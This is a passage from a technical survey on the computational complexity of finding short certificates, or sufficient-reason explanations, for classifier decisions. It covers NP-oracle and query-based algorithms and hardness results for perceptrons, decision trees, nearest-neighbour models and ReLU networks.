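If a share p of all inputs has output 1, the balanced influence of a feature is its ordinary influence divided by 4p(1 − p). The divisor is the same for every feature, so balancing doesn't change their ranking, but it makes the numbers large enough to measure. For Φ, p = 5/8, so the divisor is 15/16, which raises an influence of 3/4 to 4/5 and one of 1/4 to 4/15. Every non-constant function has a feature with balanced influence of at least 1/n, and a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a feature whose balanced influence is within a factor of 2 of the highest.

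### Drawing inputs from a rare class

For the AND of 50 features, drawing random inputs until one has output 1 would take about 10¹⁵ attempts. Blanc and colleagues use the NP oracle instead. Drawing a satisfying assignment of a circuit, with each one equally likely, is called uniform generation. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 how to do this approximately with an NP oracle, and Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, made the distribution exactly uniform. To draw an input with output 0, one applies the same method to the negated circuit.

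A randomized algorithm can use a SAT solver to sample a formula's satisfying assignments roughly uniformly. A single call to the solver is not enough, because it may return the same assignment every time. The algorithm therefore usually uses a random hash function to divide the satisfying assignments into many small cells. It picks a cell at random, uses the solver to list the assignments in it, and picks one of those at random. If the cells are roughly equal in size, every assignment has roughly the same chance of being picked.

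*Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) presents UniGen, a program that samples satisfying assignments of formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. It guarantees that each assignment's probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of uniform, where the user chooses ε. Blanc and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, say that approximate uniformity is good enough for certification.

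The number of samples is a bigger obstacle. The proof requires estimates within 1/(4n) of the true balanced influence, each with a failure probability of at most 1/(4n²). For 100 features, Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 900,000 samples each time the algorithm chooses a feature, and each sample takes several solver calls. Since the estimates only need to be accurate to within a factor of 2, a sharper analysis reduces the number of samples from order n² log n to order n log n.

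A randomized algorithm can also find the most influential feature by approximate counting. For each feature i, it builds a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly those inputs where flipping i changes f. The feature whose circuit has the most satisfying assignments is the most influential. Exact counts would need an oracle much stronger than NP, but counts within 25% of the true values are enough here, and a randomized algorithm can compute those with an NP oracle.

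### Making the function constant

The main subroutine ignores x. It looks for any small set of features, with values for them, that makes the function constant:

1. Ask the solver whether the function is constant, and stop if it is.
2. Estimate the balanced influence of every remaining feature.
3. Set the feature with the largest estimate to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss.
4. Return to step 1 with the simplified circuit.

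For Φ, the subroutine starts with x₃. With probability 1/2 it sets x₃ to 0, which guarantees that the output is 1. Otherwise x₁ AND x₂ remains, and both features have balanced influence 2/3. Suppose it picks x₁ next. If it sets x₁ to 0, the search ends. Otherwise it must also fix x₂. The subroutine therefore fixes one, two or three features, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The proof that this ends quickly whenever k = Cert(f) is small tracks the total influence, the sum of the influences of all features. This equals the number of features whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. A certificate for an input must contain every such feature, so the total is at most k at the start. Fixing a feature by a coin toss lowers the total, on average, by that feature's influence. In Φ, the total is 5/4. Fixing x₃ leaves a total of 0 or 1, with an average of 1/2, so the average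 drop is 3/4, the influence of x₃.

Each drop is a substantial part of what remains. A function with Cert(f) = k always has a decision tree of depth at most k², and O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that some feature then has influence at least 4p(1 − p)/k². The total influence is at most 4p(1 − p)k. The most influential feature therefore accounts for at least 1/k³ of the total, and the average total shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − 1/k³ with every step. (With estimates that are only accurate to within a factor of 2, the factor is 1 − 1/(2k³), which doubles the number of steps.)

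The total cannot go on shrinking forever without reaching 0. If the function still takes both values, each value has a certificate of at most k features, and the inputs that agree with that certificate make up at least 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. So p(1 − p) cannot be much smaller than 2⁻ᵏ unless it is 0, and neither can the total influence, which is never less than 4p(1 − p). Shrinking the average from k to well below 2⁻ᵏ takes on the order of k³ · k steps, so the subroutine fixes O(k⁴) features. (The overview in the paper says O(k⁵) at one point, but the proof gives k⁴.)

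A single run stays within this bound with probability at least 1/2. Running the subroutine 20 times and keeping the smallest set reduces the risk of failure to less than one in a million. None of this requires knowing Cert(f) in advance.

### From some input to the given one

The subroutine returns a certificate for the inputs that match its coin tosses, and x may not be one of them. To find a certificate for x, Blanc and colleagues use the fact that every certificate for output 0 shares a feature with every certificate for output 1. If two such certificates had no feature in common, some input would agree with both, and the function would have to output both 0 and 1 on that input.

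Suppose the subroutine returns a set S whose coin-toss values force the output 0. Every certificate for output 1 then contains at least one feature of S. The algorithm discards the coin-toss values and sets the features in S to their values in x. Any input that agrees with x on S and has output 1 had a certificate of at most k features. At least one of those is now fixed, so at most k − 1 remain. The largest certificate size for output 1 therefore falls by at least one, and the largest size for output 0 does not rise. If S forces the output 1 instead, the same argument works with the outputs exchanged.

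The algorithm repeatedly runs the subroutine on the remaining function and adds the new features to the set. Both sizes are at most k at the start and each round lowers one of them, so the function becomes constant within 2k rounds. The accumulated features then form a certificate for x. Each round adds O(k⁴) features, so there are O(k⁵) in total. Before stopping, the algorithm uses the solver to check that the set is a certificate, so unlucky coin tosses can make the set too large but can't make it an invalid certificate.

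For Φ at (1,1,0), one round is enough, because the subroutine always fixes x₃ and holding x₃ at 0 determines the output. At (1,1,1), the first round may return {3}, which leaves x₁ AND x₂, and later rounds add the other two features. The result {1,2,3} has one feature too many, which a final pass of greedy deletion would remove with at most n more solver calls.

The addressing function with 1,024 data bits shows the advantage over greedy deletion alone. Each address bit has influence 1/2, because flipping it selects a different data bit, while each data bit starts with influence 1/1,024. The subroutine therefore fixes at least nine of the ten address bits before it fixes any data bits. With accurate estimates, the algorithm ends with at most 14 features for every input, however it breaks ties.

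### What the fifth power is worth

If Cert(f) is n^0.1, the bound on the certificate's size is of order n^0.5. For a million features, ignoring the constant factor, that is about 1,000 features when 4 would always be enough. If Cert(f) is n^0.2 or more, the bound is at least of order n, which is no help because a certificate never needs more than n features.

The constant factor also matters, because the steps in the proof add up to a bound of about 390 features when Cert(f) = 2 and about 950,000 when Cert(f) = 10. The theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier with fewer features than that, although the algorithm does far better than its bound on the addressing function.

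The theorem is therefore informative only for functions whose output always depends on few features. Any function with Cert(f) = n^0.1 has a decision tree that reads at most n^0.2 features of each input. Decision trees of depth n^0.1 have certificates this small, and they can compute a wide variety of functions. The theorem is uninformative for the majority function, because every certificate for it contains at least half of the features. The same is true for image classifiers if exact certificates for images cover most of the picture, as Wäldchen and colleagues expect.

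The features that the decision tree reads on x form a certificate, so x always has a certificate of at most k² features. The standard proof that the tree exists uses rounds like those above, but each round fixes a smallest set of features that makes the function constant, and this set has at most k features. Nobody knows how to find such a set with an NP oracle, so the algorithm uses the subroutine's sets of k⁴ features instead, which is why its bound has a fifth power rather than a square.

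### Two open problems

Blanc and colleagues ask whether a BPP^NP algorithm can always find a certificate of O(Cert(f)) features. A perfect subroutine would not be enough to settle this, because 2k rounds that each add k features still give a total of order k². For monotone functions, Gupta and Manoj (*An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, 2022) give an algorithm that finds a certificate of at most Cert(f) features without a SAT solver. The question still seems to be open for general circuits as of December 2026.

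The other problem is computing Cert(f) itself. This is comparatively easy given a complete table of f's outputs. Aaronson, in *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties*, credits Czort with an algorithm that takes time of order N^1.585 log N for a table with N = 2ⁿ rows. The problem becomes NP-complete if f is defined on only some inputs and the table lists only those. If f is given as a circuit, the problem is in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, but nobody knows whether it is hard for that level.

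A rough estimate of Cert(f) needs much less. Let s be the largest number of features, over all inputs, whose individual flips change the output. Every certificate for an input that reaches this maximum contains all s features, so Cert(f) is at least s. Whether Cert(f) is also at most some fixed power of s was long unknown. Aaronson lists an equivalent question as open, and Hao Huang settled it in 2019 with a proof that implies Cert(f) ≤ s⁵. Finding s is easy with an NP oracle, since an input where many flips change the output is a short proof that s is large. For 1,000 features, binary search finds s in ten solver calls, which places Cert(f) between s and s⁵. This does not produce a certificate for any input, and it leaves open how hard it is to approximate Cert(f) within a constant factor.

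The closest result on exact computation concerns the depth of the shallowest decision tree for f, which lies between Cert(f) and Cert(f)². Loff and Milovanov, in *The Hardness of Decision Tree Complexity*, prove that computing this depth from a circuit is PSPACE-complete. They describe it as a game in which Alice names a feature, Bob chooses its value, and Alice wins if the function is constant after a given number of rounds. Their proof does not carry over to Cert(f), because the number of alternating moves in the game grows with the depth, while the definition of Cert(f) has only three alternations. Although the depth is PSPACE-hard to compute exactly, the same ten solver calls that bracket Cert(f) also bracket the depth between s and s¹⁰.

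Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, fix a known input z and ask how many features of an unknown input an algorithm must read to accept it if it equals z and reject it if its output differs from that of z. For the worst z, the answer is exactly Cert(f), and they prove that this also holds for randomized algorithms that never make an error. They count only the features read, not the time needed to work out from a circuit which features to read.

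## Can short explanations be found for most inputs by queries alone?

The algorithm in the previous section needs the classifier's circuit, because a SAT solver works on a formula. An outside auditor may only be able to make queries, which means submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, find explanations by queries alone, in polynomial time and without an oracle. In exchange, they accept ε-error certificates instead of exact ones, and their method may fail on some inputs.

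They compare the size of their explanations with the average certificate complexity A, which is the mean of Cert(f, x) over all inputs x. For the running example Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃, the four inputs with x₃ = 0 have certificates of one feature and the other four need two, so A = 1.5, while Cert(Φ) = 2. The gap can be much larger. For an AND of 50 features, Cert(f) is 50 because the all-ones input needs every feature, but A is barely above 1 because a single 0 is a certificate for any other input.

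The theorem holds for every classifier f on n binary features and for all ε and β between 0 and 1. For all but a fraction β of uniformly random inputs, the algorithm returns an ε-error certificate whose size is polynomial in A, 1/ε and 1/β. This size bound does not depend on n, but the running time and the number of queries are polynomial in n as well as in these quantities.

### Following one path through a tree

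The explanations come from a decision tree T that agrees with the classifier on nearly all inputs. The explanation for an input x consists of the features that T tests on the path from its root to x's leaf. These features are an exact certificate for T's own answer.

Suppose T is wrong on at most a share εβ/2 of all inputs. The path of x can then fail to be an ε-error certificate for two reasons:

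- T is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs that reach the same leaf as x. Such leaves receive at most a share β/2 of all inputs, since otherwise T would make more mistakes than we assumed.
- T is wrong about x itself. This happens for at most a share εβ/2 of all inputs.

Together, these cases make up at most a fraction β of inputs. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, T may be wrong on up to 0.25% of inputs, and the paths then fail for at most 2.75% of all inputs.

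A tree this accurate may be too large to build. At depth 40, it can have about 10¹² leaves, but explaining one decision takes only the 40 tests on one path. Blanc and colleagues therefore compute only the path that x follows. A fixed rule chooses each feature to test, based on the classifier and the values already set. The algorithm sets that feature to its value in x and applies the rule again to the simplified classifier, until it reaches a chosen depth. It can query the simplified classifier by querying f with the tested features held at their values in x.

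At the end, the algorithm checks the path's features by sampling. If the output changes too often, the algorithm reports a failure instead of returning a bad explanation. The algorithm can also run this test after every step and stop at the first success, which can only make the explanation shorter.

If the algorithm reuses its random choices, all the explanations come from the same tree. The explanations for two loan applicants then start with the same feature and match until they reach a feature on which the applicants differ. This consistency can make explanations longer. In the running example, the rule tests x₃ first, so the full path for (1,1,1) contains all three features, although {1,2} is a certificate.

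### Choosing the next feature

The rule uses noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input independently gets a new random value with some small probability p. For each feature, the algorithm estimates the average noise sensitivity after setting that feature to 0 or 1. It chooses the feature with the lowest average.

Suppose the classifier outputs the parity of two features i and j, and ignores the other n − 2. With p = 0.1, the quantities are:

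| Features held | Probability that the output stays the same | Remaining noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0.095 |
| one irrelevant feature | 1/2 | 0.095 |
| i or j | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| i and j | 1 | 0 |

Anchors greedily adds features by the probability that the output stays the same. No single feature raises this probability, so the first choice is arbitrary, and Blanc and colleagues note that the method may add all n − 2 irrelevant features. If it breaks ties at random among 1,000 features, it ends up with about 335 on average. Anchors can also keep several candidate sets at once, but that version also fails on similar functions. Noise sensitivity identifies i and j immediately, so two steps are enough. Since A = 2 for this classifier, the theorem also guarantees an explanation size that does not depend on n.

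Standard programs for learning decision trees have the same weakness as Anchors. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, note that a tree with four leaves computes the parity of two features exactly, but these programs may build a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before they do better than guessing. They introduced the noise-based rule to avoid this. Up to a constant factor, it gives feature i the score

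Σ (1 − p)^|S| · c(S)²,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i, and c(S) is the correlation between the output and the parity of the features in S. The standard programs consider only sets with one feature. The influence of a feature, which the previous section used, is the same sum without the factor (1 − p)^|S|. It gives full weight to a parity of 1,000 features, although holding a few of them reveals nothing about the output. With p = 0.1, the noise-based score multiplies that term by about 10⁻⁴⁶.

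Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020) prove in *Reconstructing Decision Trees* that, as long as the tree is not close to f, each layer of tests the rule adds considerably lowers the noise sensitivity averaged over the leaves. This average cannot fall below 0, so this can happen only a limited number of times. If some tree of depth D is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, the rule produces a tree of depth O((D/ε)³) that is wrong on at most a share O(ε) of them. The number of queries for each path grows only with log n, because the same random inputs can be used to estimate the scores of all n features.

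### Why short certificates imply a shallow tree

It remains to show that a shallow tree exists whenever the average certificate is short. The earlier bound of Cert(f)² on decision tree depth is not enough, because a few inputs with long certificates can make Cert(f) large. *Reimer's inequality and Tardos' conjecture* (Smyth, 2002) proved a version that allows exceptions, which Gábor Tardos had conjectured in 1989. If all but a fraction ε³/30 of inputs have certificates of at most m features, then some tree of depth O(m²/ε³) is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

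If inputs need A features on average, at most a fraction ε³/30 of them can need more than 30A/ε³ features. Setting m = 30A/ε³ in Smyth's theorem then gives a depth of O(A²/ε⁹).

The resulting bound on explanation size is enormous. The tree must be accurate to within about εβ, which makes the depth in Smyth's theorem O(A²/(εβ)⁹), and the noise-based rule raises this to O(A⁶/(εβ)³⁰). With ε = β = 0.1, the factor 1/(εβ)³⁰ alone is 10⁶⁰, more than the number of features in any classifier. The theorem shows that explanations need not grow with n, but its bound is too large to be useful for any actual model.

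The average certificate size can also be misleading, because it is based on exact certificates. In the earlier hash example, inputs that start with 1 need more than 970 of the 1,000 features, so the average is above 480. Yet the classifier almost always outputs the input's first bit, which the noise-based rule chooses first.

### How the method avoids the hardness results

The proofs of NP^PP-completeness and of hardness of approximation already assume uniformly random features, so that assumption is not what makes the problem easier here. Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness by making two concessions:

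- The algorithm has to succeed on most inputs, not on every input.
- The size of the explanation only has to be polynomial in the model's average certificate complexity, 1/ε and 1/β, not close to the smallest possible size for the given input.

The earlier reduction from SAT shows the effect of the first concession. It turned a formula with 10 variables into a classifier with 19,672 features, and whether the all-ones input had a small explanation depended on whether the formula was satisfiable. But on a random input, all ten variables are false with probability of about 92%. If the formula is true in that case, it is obviously satisfiable, so we can assume it is false. The classifier then outputs 0 on at least 92% of inputs, and for each of these, the empty set is a 0.1-error certificate. The algorithm can return it without determining whether the formula is satisfiable. The guarantee is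 certain to cover the all-ones input only if β is below 2^(−19,672), and the running time is polynomial in 1/β.

Because of the second concession, some inputs must be exceptions. The AND of 50 features has an average certificate size of about 1, but for any ε below 1/2, an explanation of the all-ones input must contain all 50 features. So no algorithm could keep its explanations within a fixed polynomial of the average certificate size for every input.

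The exceptions may be the decisions that people want explained. If a fraud detector flags 1% of random inputs and β = 0.05, the algorithm may fail on every flagged input. Real inputs may also be a tiny share of all possible inputs. Almost every random pattern of pixels looks like noise, so the theorem would still hold if the algorithm failed on every real photograph. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, call the dependence on the uniform distribution a significant shortcoming.

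### Exact certificates from queries

*The Query Complexity of Certification* studies how many queries it takes to find exact certificates for every input, not just most. For arbitrary classifiers, the number is exponential in k = Cert(f). Suppose the output is 1 only if k hidden features have k hidden values. A query matches all k values with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and until one does, every answer is 0 and gives almost no information about which features matter. Finding a certificate therefore takes on the order of 2ᵏ queries, about a billion for k = 30, even if the certificate is allowed to be considerably larger than k. If a small error is allowed, this example is no longer hard, because the empty set is an ε-error certificate for almost every input.

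For small k, random examples are enough to find a short certificate. An algorithm can list all sets of k features and discard a set when some example agrees with x on it but has a different output. Each example eliminates a given set that is not a certificate with probability at least 4⁻ᵏ. (The paper has 2⁻ᵏ, which leaves out the probability that the example agrees with x on the set.) For 1,000 features and k = 5, about 35,000 examples eliminate all the wrong sets with 99% probability. But checking the 8 × 10¹² sets takes far longer than making the queries.

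Monotone classifiers need far fewer queries. Greedy deletion takes at most n queries, and Blanc and colleagues prove that methods that change one feature at a time cannot do much better. Their algorithm takes O(k⁸ log n) queries, and Gupta and Manoj reduce this to O(k log n) by binary search. If the output is 1, only the features with the value 1 matter. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm numbers these features and finds the smallest s such that the output stays 1 when the first s of them keep their value and all other features are set to 0. It keeps feature s and repeats the search among the features before it, until the kept features alone are enough to make the output 1.

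For 1,000 features and Cert(f) = 4, this takes at most 44 queries. Any algorithm needs on the order of k log n queries, because each answer is a single bit and any set of k features might be the certificate. An algorithm that sees only random examples, rather than choosing its queries, needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples even when the classifier is monotone.

As with greedy deletion, the result has at most Cert(f) features but may not be the smallest certificate for the given input. For (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ at (1,1,1), the algorithm first finds feature 2 and then feature 1, although {3} is enough. Gupta and Manoj prove that finding the smallest certificate can take at least half as many queries as there are sets of k features, where k is now the size of the smallest certificate for that input. Their proof uses a classifier that outputs 0 if fewer than k features are 1 and 1 if more than k are.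 If exactly k are 1, it outputs 1 only if those features are a particular hidden set. At the all-ones input, that set is the only certificate with k features. For n = 100 and k = 10, finding it can take more than 8 × 10¹² queries. But any 11 features are also a certificate, so the search shortens the explanation by only one feature.

### Other features and distributions

Blanc and colleagues do not think their result requires binary features or uniform inputs. Smyth's theorem holds whenever the features are independent, and the step from trees to explanations works for any distribution. Extending the result would still require an analysis of the noise-based rule. Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about features and inputs, but they also change what counts as an explanation.

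*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) allows independent features with any finite number of values, but explains the whole model instead of a single decision. It uses the value defined earlier, the probability that two random inputs get the same output if they agree on a set S. This value equals (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of c(T)² over all subsets T of S, including the empty set. For Φ and S = {3}, W is 1/16 + 9/16 = 10/16, so the value is 26/32, as in the earlier table.

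The algorithm uses queries to find all large correlations, discards features that contribute little, and tries every set of at most k of the remaining features. With high probability, the result is within ε of the best value any k features can achieve. The running time is polynomial in n and (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take.

In their experiments with hidden parities of two or more features, greedy addition found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the new algorithm found it in every run. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, where the new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy addition in 211. On these datasets, greedy addition never lost more than 0.018 in value. It took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features.

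*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* explains single decisions and gives a guarantee for every input, under distributions that can concentrate around the input x being explained. Each explanation is a weighted sum of at most k features that equals the classifier's output at x, where outputs are −1 or 1. Its error is the probability that a random input with the same weighted sum as x gets a different output. This error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error, which is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the weighted sum and the output. A larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to x, and σ = 0 gives the uniform distribution.

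This guarantee is useful only if a short weighted sum approximates the classifier well near x. For the parity of two features with uniform inputs, every such sum has a fidelity error above 1/4. With k = 2, the bound on the probability of a changed output is then greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

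## For which kinds of model is the search easy?

The hardness proofs for circuits and ReLU networks use the full flexibility of these models. Simpler models are easier to explain, but not for every task. Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), and multilayer perceptrons, which are ReLU networks. A perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. An FBDD is like a decision tree, except that branches may rejoin and no path tests a feature twice.

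Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, added ensembles, in which several models vote. The table assumes 0/1 features. Its last column covers counting the inputs that agree with x on a given set of features and have output 1. The rows for nearest-neighbour and additive models follow from short arguments below.

| Model | Check a certificate | Minimum-size certificate | Fewest changes that flip the output | Count completions |
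|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| Additive, one feature per component | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| Decision tree or FBDD | P | NP-complete | P | P |
| Fixed number of voting trees | P | NP-complete | P | P |
| Nearest neighbour (one neighbour) | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Additive, three features per component | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
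| Any number of voting trees | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Five voting perceptrons | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another for a given task if the task is in a lower complexity class for the first kind. By this standard, perceptrons are more interpretable than decision trees for finding minimum-size certificates but less interpretable for counting.

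### Why perceptrons are easy

A perceptron with weights (5, 3, 2, −1) and bias −5 computes a total of 5 + 3 − 5 = 3 on the input (1,1,0,0), so it outputs 1. The output stays 1 as long as the free features lower the total by no more than 3.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Largest loss if the feature is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

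If we hold only feature 1, the others can lower the total by 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, which is too much: the input (1,0,0,1) gives −1. Any other single feature leaves feature 1 free, which costs 5. If we hold features 1 and 2, the rest can lower the total by only 1. The smallest certificate therefore has two features. (The set {1,4} also works, because the total then falls to exactly 0 at worst.)

The same procedure works for every perceptron. It sorts the features by their losses and holds those with the largest losses fixed until the sum of the remaining losses fits within the margin. No other set of the same size can do better, because the losses are additive and exchanging a held feature for one with a larger loss never increases the remaining sum.

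### Why decision trees are harder

In a decision tree, the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free. Barceló and colleagues use this to encode the dominating set problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes in a network of one-way links such that every node outside the set has a link from a node in it. This problem is NP-hard even if the links never form a loop, so finding the smallest explanation for a decision tree's decision is also NP-hard.

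The construction gives each node a feature and numbers the nodes so that every link leads from a lower to a higher number. The tree tests the features from the highest number to the lowest until one is 0. If that feature belongs to node i, the tree then tests the features of the nodes with a link to i and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Those nodes have lower numbers than i, so the path has not already tested their features. The input to explain has every feature set to 1, and the tree outputs 1 for it.

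For the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, {1,3} is both the smallest dominating set and the smallest certificate. Holding features 1 and 2 fixed instead would fail because features 3 and 4 could both be 0, and the tree would then reach the 0 at node 4, test node 3, and output 0. In general, if a set S contains neither node i nor any node with a link to i, setting feature i and all lower free features to 0, and all higher free features to 1, makes the output 0. If S is dominating, some node in S has a link to the node where the tree reaches its first 0, so the output cannot change.

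The smallest exact certificate for a decision tree is still easy to approximate. Each leaf with the opposite output gives a list of the features on which x differs from the path to that leaf. A certificate must contain at least one feature from every list, since otherwise some input could match x on every feature in the certificate and still reach the leaf. For the chain, the lists are {3,4}, {2,3}, {1,2} and {1}. Repeatedly choosing the feature that appears in the most lists not yet covered gives a certificate at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest, where m is the number of such leaves. For 1,000 leaves, the factor is less than 8.

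With errors allowed, this guarantee disappears. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases for decision trees, where any other small constant could replace 0.1:

- some set of at most n^0.1 features keeps the output with probability at least 0.9;
- every set of fewer than n − n^0.1 features keeps it with probability below 0.1.

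The earlier reduction from SAT does not carry over to decision trees, so Kozachinskiy starts from a problem with clauses of k variables, in which a clause is satisfied if exactly one of its variables is true. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances where all the clauses can be satisfied together from instances where at most half can.

The tree uses some extra features to pick a clause at random and then tests that clause's variables. The test succeeds with probability 3/4 if exactly one of these variables is free and at most 5/8 otherwise, so leaving a variable free corresponds to making it true. Holding the extra features at chosen values could ensure that only convenient clauses come up. To discourage this, the tree outputs 1 immediately if most of the extra features are 0, which is less likely when some of them are held at 1.

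This produces only a small difference in probability, of order 1/√(log m) for m clauses. The tree therefore repeats the test on about log m fresh copies of the features and outputs 1 if enough of the tests succeed. This increases its depth to order log² m and its size to about m^(log m), which is quasi-polynomial, or slightly more than polynomial. The theorem therefore assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

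Arenas and colleagues found that even minimum-size ε-error certificates take only polynomial time to compute for trees in which every subtree shares at most a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree.

### Changing the output

Changing the features with the largest losses flips a perceptron's output in the fewest changes. In the example, changing feature 1 is enough, since its loss of 5 exceeds the margin of 3. In a decision tree or FBDD, an algorithm can work up from the leaves and compute, for each node, the fewest changes that lead from there to the opposite output. This value is 0 at a leaf with the opposite output and infinite at any other leaf. At an inner node, it is either the value at the child that x would go to or 1 plus the value at the other child, whichever is smaller.

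Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, discuss a woman who is not applying to an academic program for the first time. Her hometown is rich, her grades are good, she has worked before, and she did well enough in the entrance exam. The classifier admits her. Four minimal sets of changes would reverse the decision:

- the hometown;
- the exam and the grades;
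- the exam and the work experience;
- the earlier application, the grades and the work experience.

Each subset-minimal certificate must share a feature with each of these sets, so every such certificate contains the hometown. One consists of the exam, the grades and the hometown. The first set also shows that she would have been rejected if only her hometown had been different, which Darwiche and Ji describe as bias. For decision trees and similar graphs, they give an algorithm that lists all the shortest sets of changes in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the length of the list. But finding even one shortest certificate is hard for these models.

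Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the fewest changes that flip a ReLU network's output is NP-hard. Their proof uses a classifier based on a graph, in which each feature stands for a node and the output is 1 if every edge has at least one endpoint with the value 1. At the all-zeros input, finding the fewest changes that flip the output means finding a smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. This set is called a smallest vertex cover, and finding one is NP-hard.

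A nearest-neighbour model can compute the same function. It stores training examples and gives each input the output of the closest one, here the one that differs from the input on the fewest features. The stored examples are the all-ones input, with output 1, and one input for each edge, with output 0, that has 0s at the edge's two endpoints and 1s elsewhere. Ties go to output 1. The all-ones example is at least as close as an edge's example exactly when the input has a 1 at one or both of that edge's endpoints.

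This one classifier accounts for three entries in the nearest-neighbour row. The smallest set of changes that flips the output at the all-zeros input is a smallest vertex cover, and so is the smallest certificate at the all-ones input. Counting the inputs with output 1 means counting vertex covers, which is #P-complete. But checking a certificate is easy. If a counterexample is closest to a stored example b, it stays closest to b when its free features, those outside the certificate, are changed to match b's. So it is enough to try one such input for each stored example with the opposite output.

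*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite problem of finding the most features that can change while the output stays the same. One of its examples is a job applicant who asks for a full-time, on-site job at a low salary, and who would be hired even if they wanted to work remotely for a higher salary. Like finding the fewest changes, this problem is in P for perceptrons and FBDDs and NP-complete for ReLU networks. In the perceptron example, up to three features can change, since the input (1,0,1,1) has a total of 1 and its output is still 1.

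### Counting, and perceptrons with errors

For a decision tree, counting completions means adding up the contributions of the leaves. For a perceptron, it means counting the combinations of weights that reach a threshold, which includes the #P-complete problem of counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its capacity. The hardness depends on the weights having many digits. If the weights are small integers, one can process the features one at a time, recording how many combinations produce each possible total. For 1,000 features and weights between −127 and 127, this takes about 127 million table entries. Barceló and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any desired relative accuracy, whatever the weights. Under standard assumptions, neither shortcut is available for ReLU networks.

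Because exact counting is hard for perceptrons, so is finding the exact size of their smallest ε-error certificates. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show that a slight tolerance in the threshold removes the difficulty. If the free features are uniformly random, the best set of k features again consists of the k features that support the output most. In the example above, these sets keep the output with the following probabilities:

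| Features held | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| {1} | 7/8 |
| {1,2} | 1 |

The probabilities never fall as k grows, so a binary search can find the smallest sufficient k, estimating each probability by sampling. Sampling can't reliably determine whether a probability meets a threshold extremely close to it. The algorithm therefore draws its threshold at random from the interval between δ − ε and δ + ε (here ε is the tolerance, not the permitted error), which makes it unlikely that the threshold is that close to any of the probabilities. With high probability, the algorithm returns a smallest set for that random threshold.

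Subercaseaux and colleagues call their algorithm computationally expensive for 500 features with a tolerance of 0.1. By their formula, it then uses about 300 million samples in each of nine search steps to keep the failure probability to a few percent. A user who accepts the probability gap defined earlier needs far fewer. Estimating each probability to within 0.05 is enough to find a set that is no larger than the smallest one for δ and that keeps the output with probability at least δ − 0.1. About 1,500 samples per step are enough for this, with a total failure probability of 1%.

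A small change in the required probability can greatly change the size of the explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a perceptron with 1,000 features, all equal to 1, where the first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the weighted sum must reach 1,250. An exact certificate needs 251 features, but fixing the first feature alone keeps the output the same with probability above 0.999999.

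The ordering of features relies on uniform inputs. If a feature with a large weight almost always has its current value, holding it fixed achieves little, and a feature with a smaller weight may be the better choice. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for features with unequal probabilities is an open question. Subset-minimal sets are less sensitive to the distribution. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for perceptrons with independent features, whatever their probabilities, a set is subset-minimal if no single feature can be dropped from it. Greedy deletion therefore cannot fail here as it can on decision trees.

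### Additive networks

In the simplest additive networks, each component takes one feature as input. With 0/1 features, such a network is a perceptron, because each component has only two possible outputs and their difference acts as a weight. With continuous features, the loss from freeing a feature is the largest drop in its component's output over all permitted values. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, can determine this drop. Refaeli and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm finds minimum-size certificates for these networks using a linear number of verification queries.

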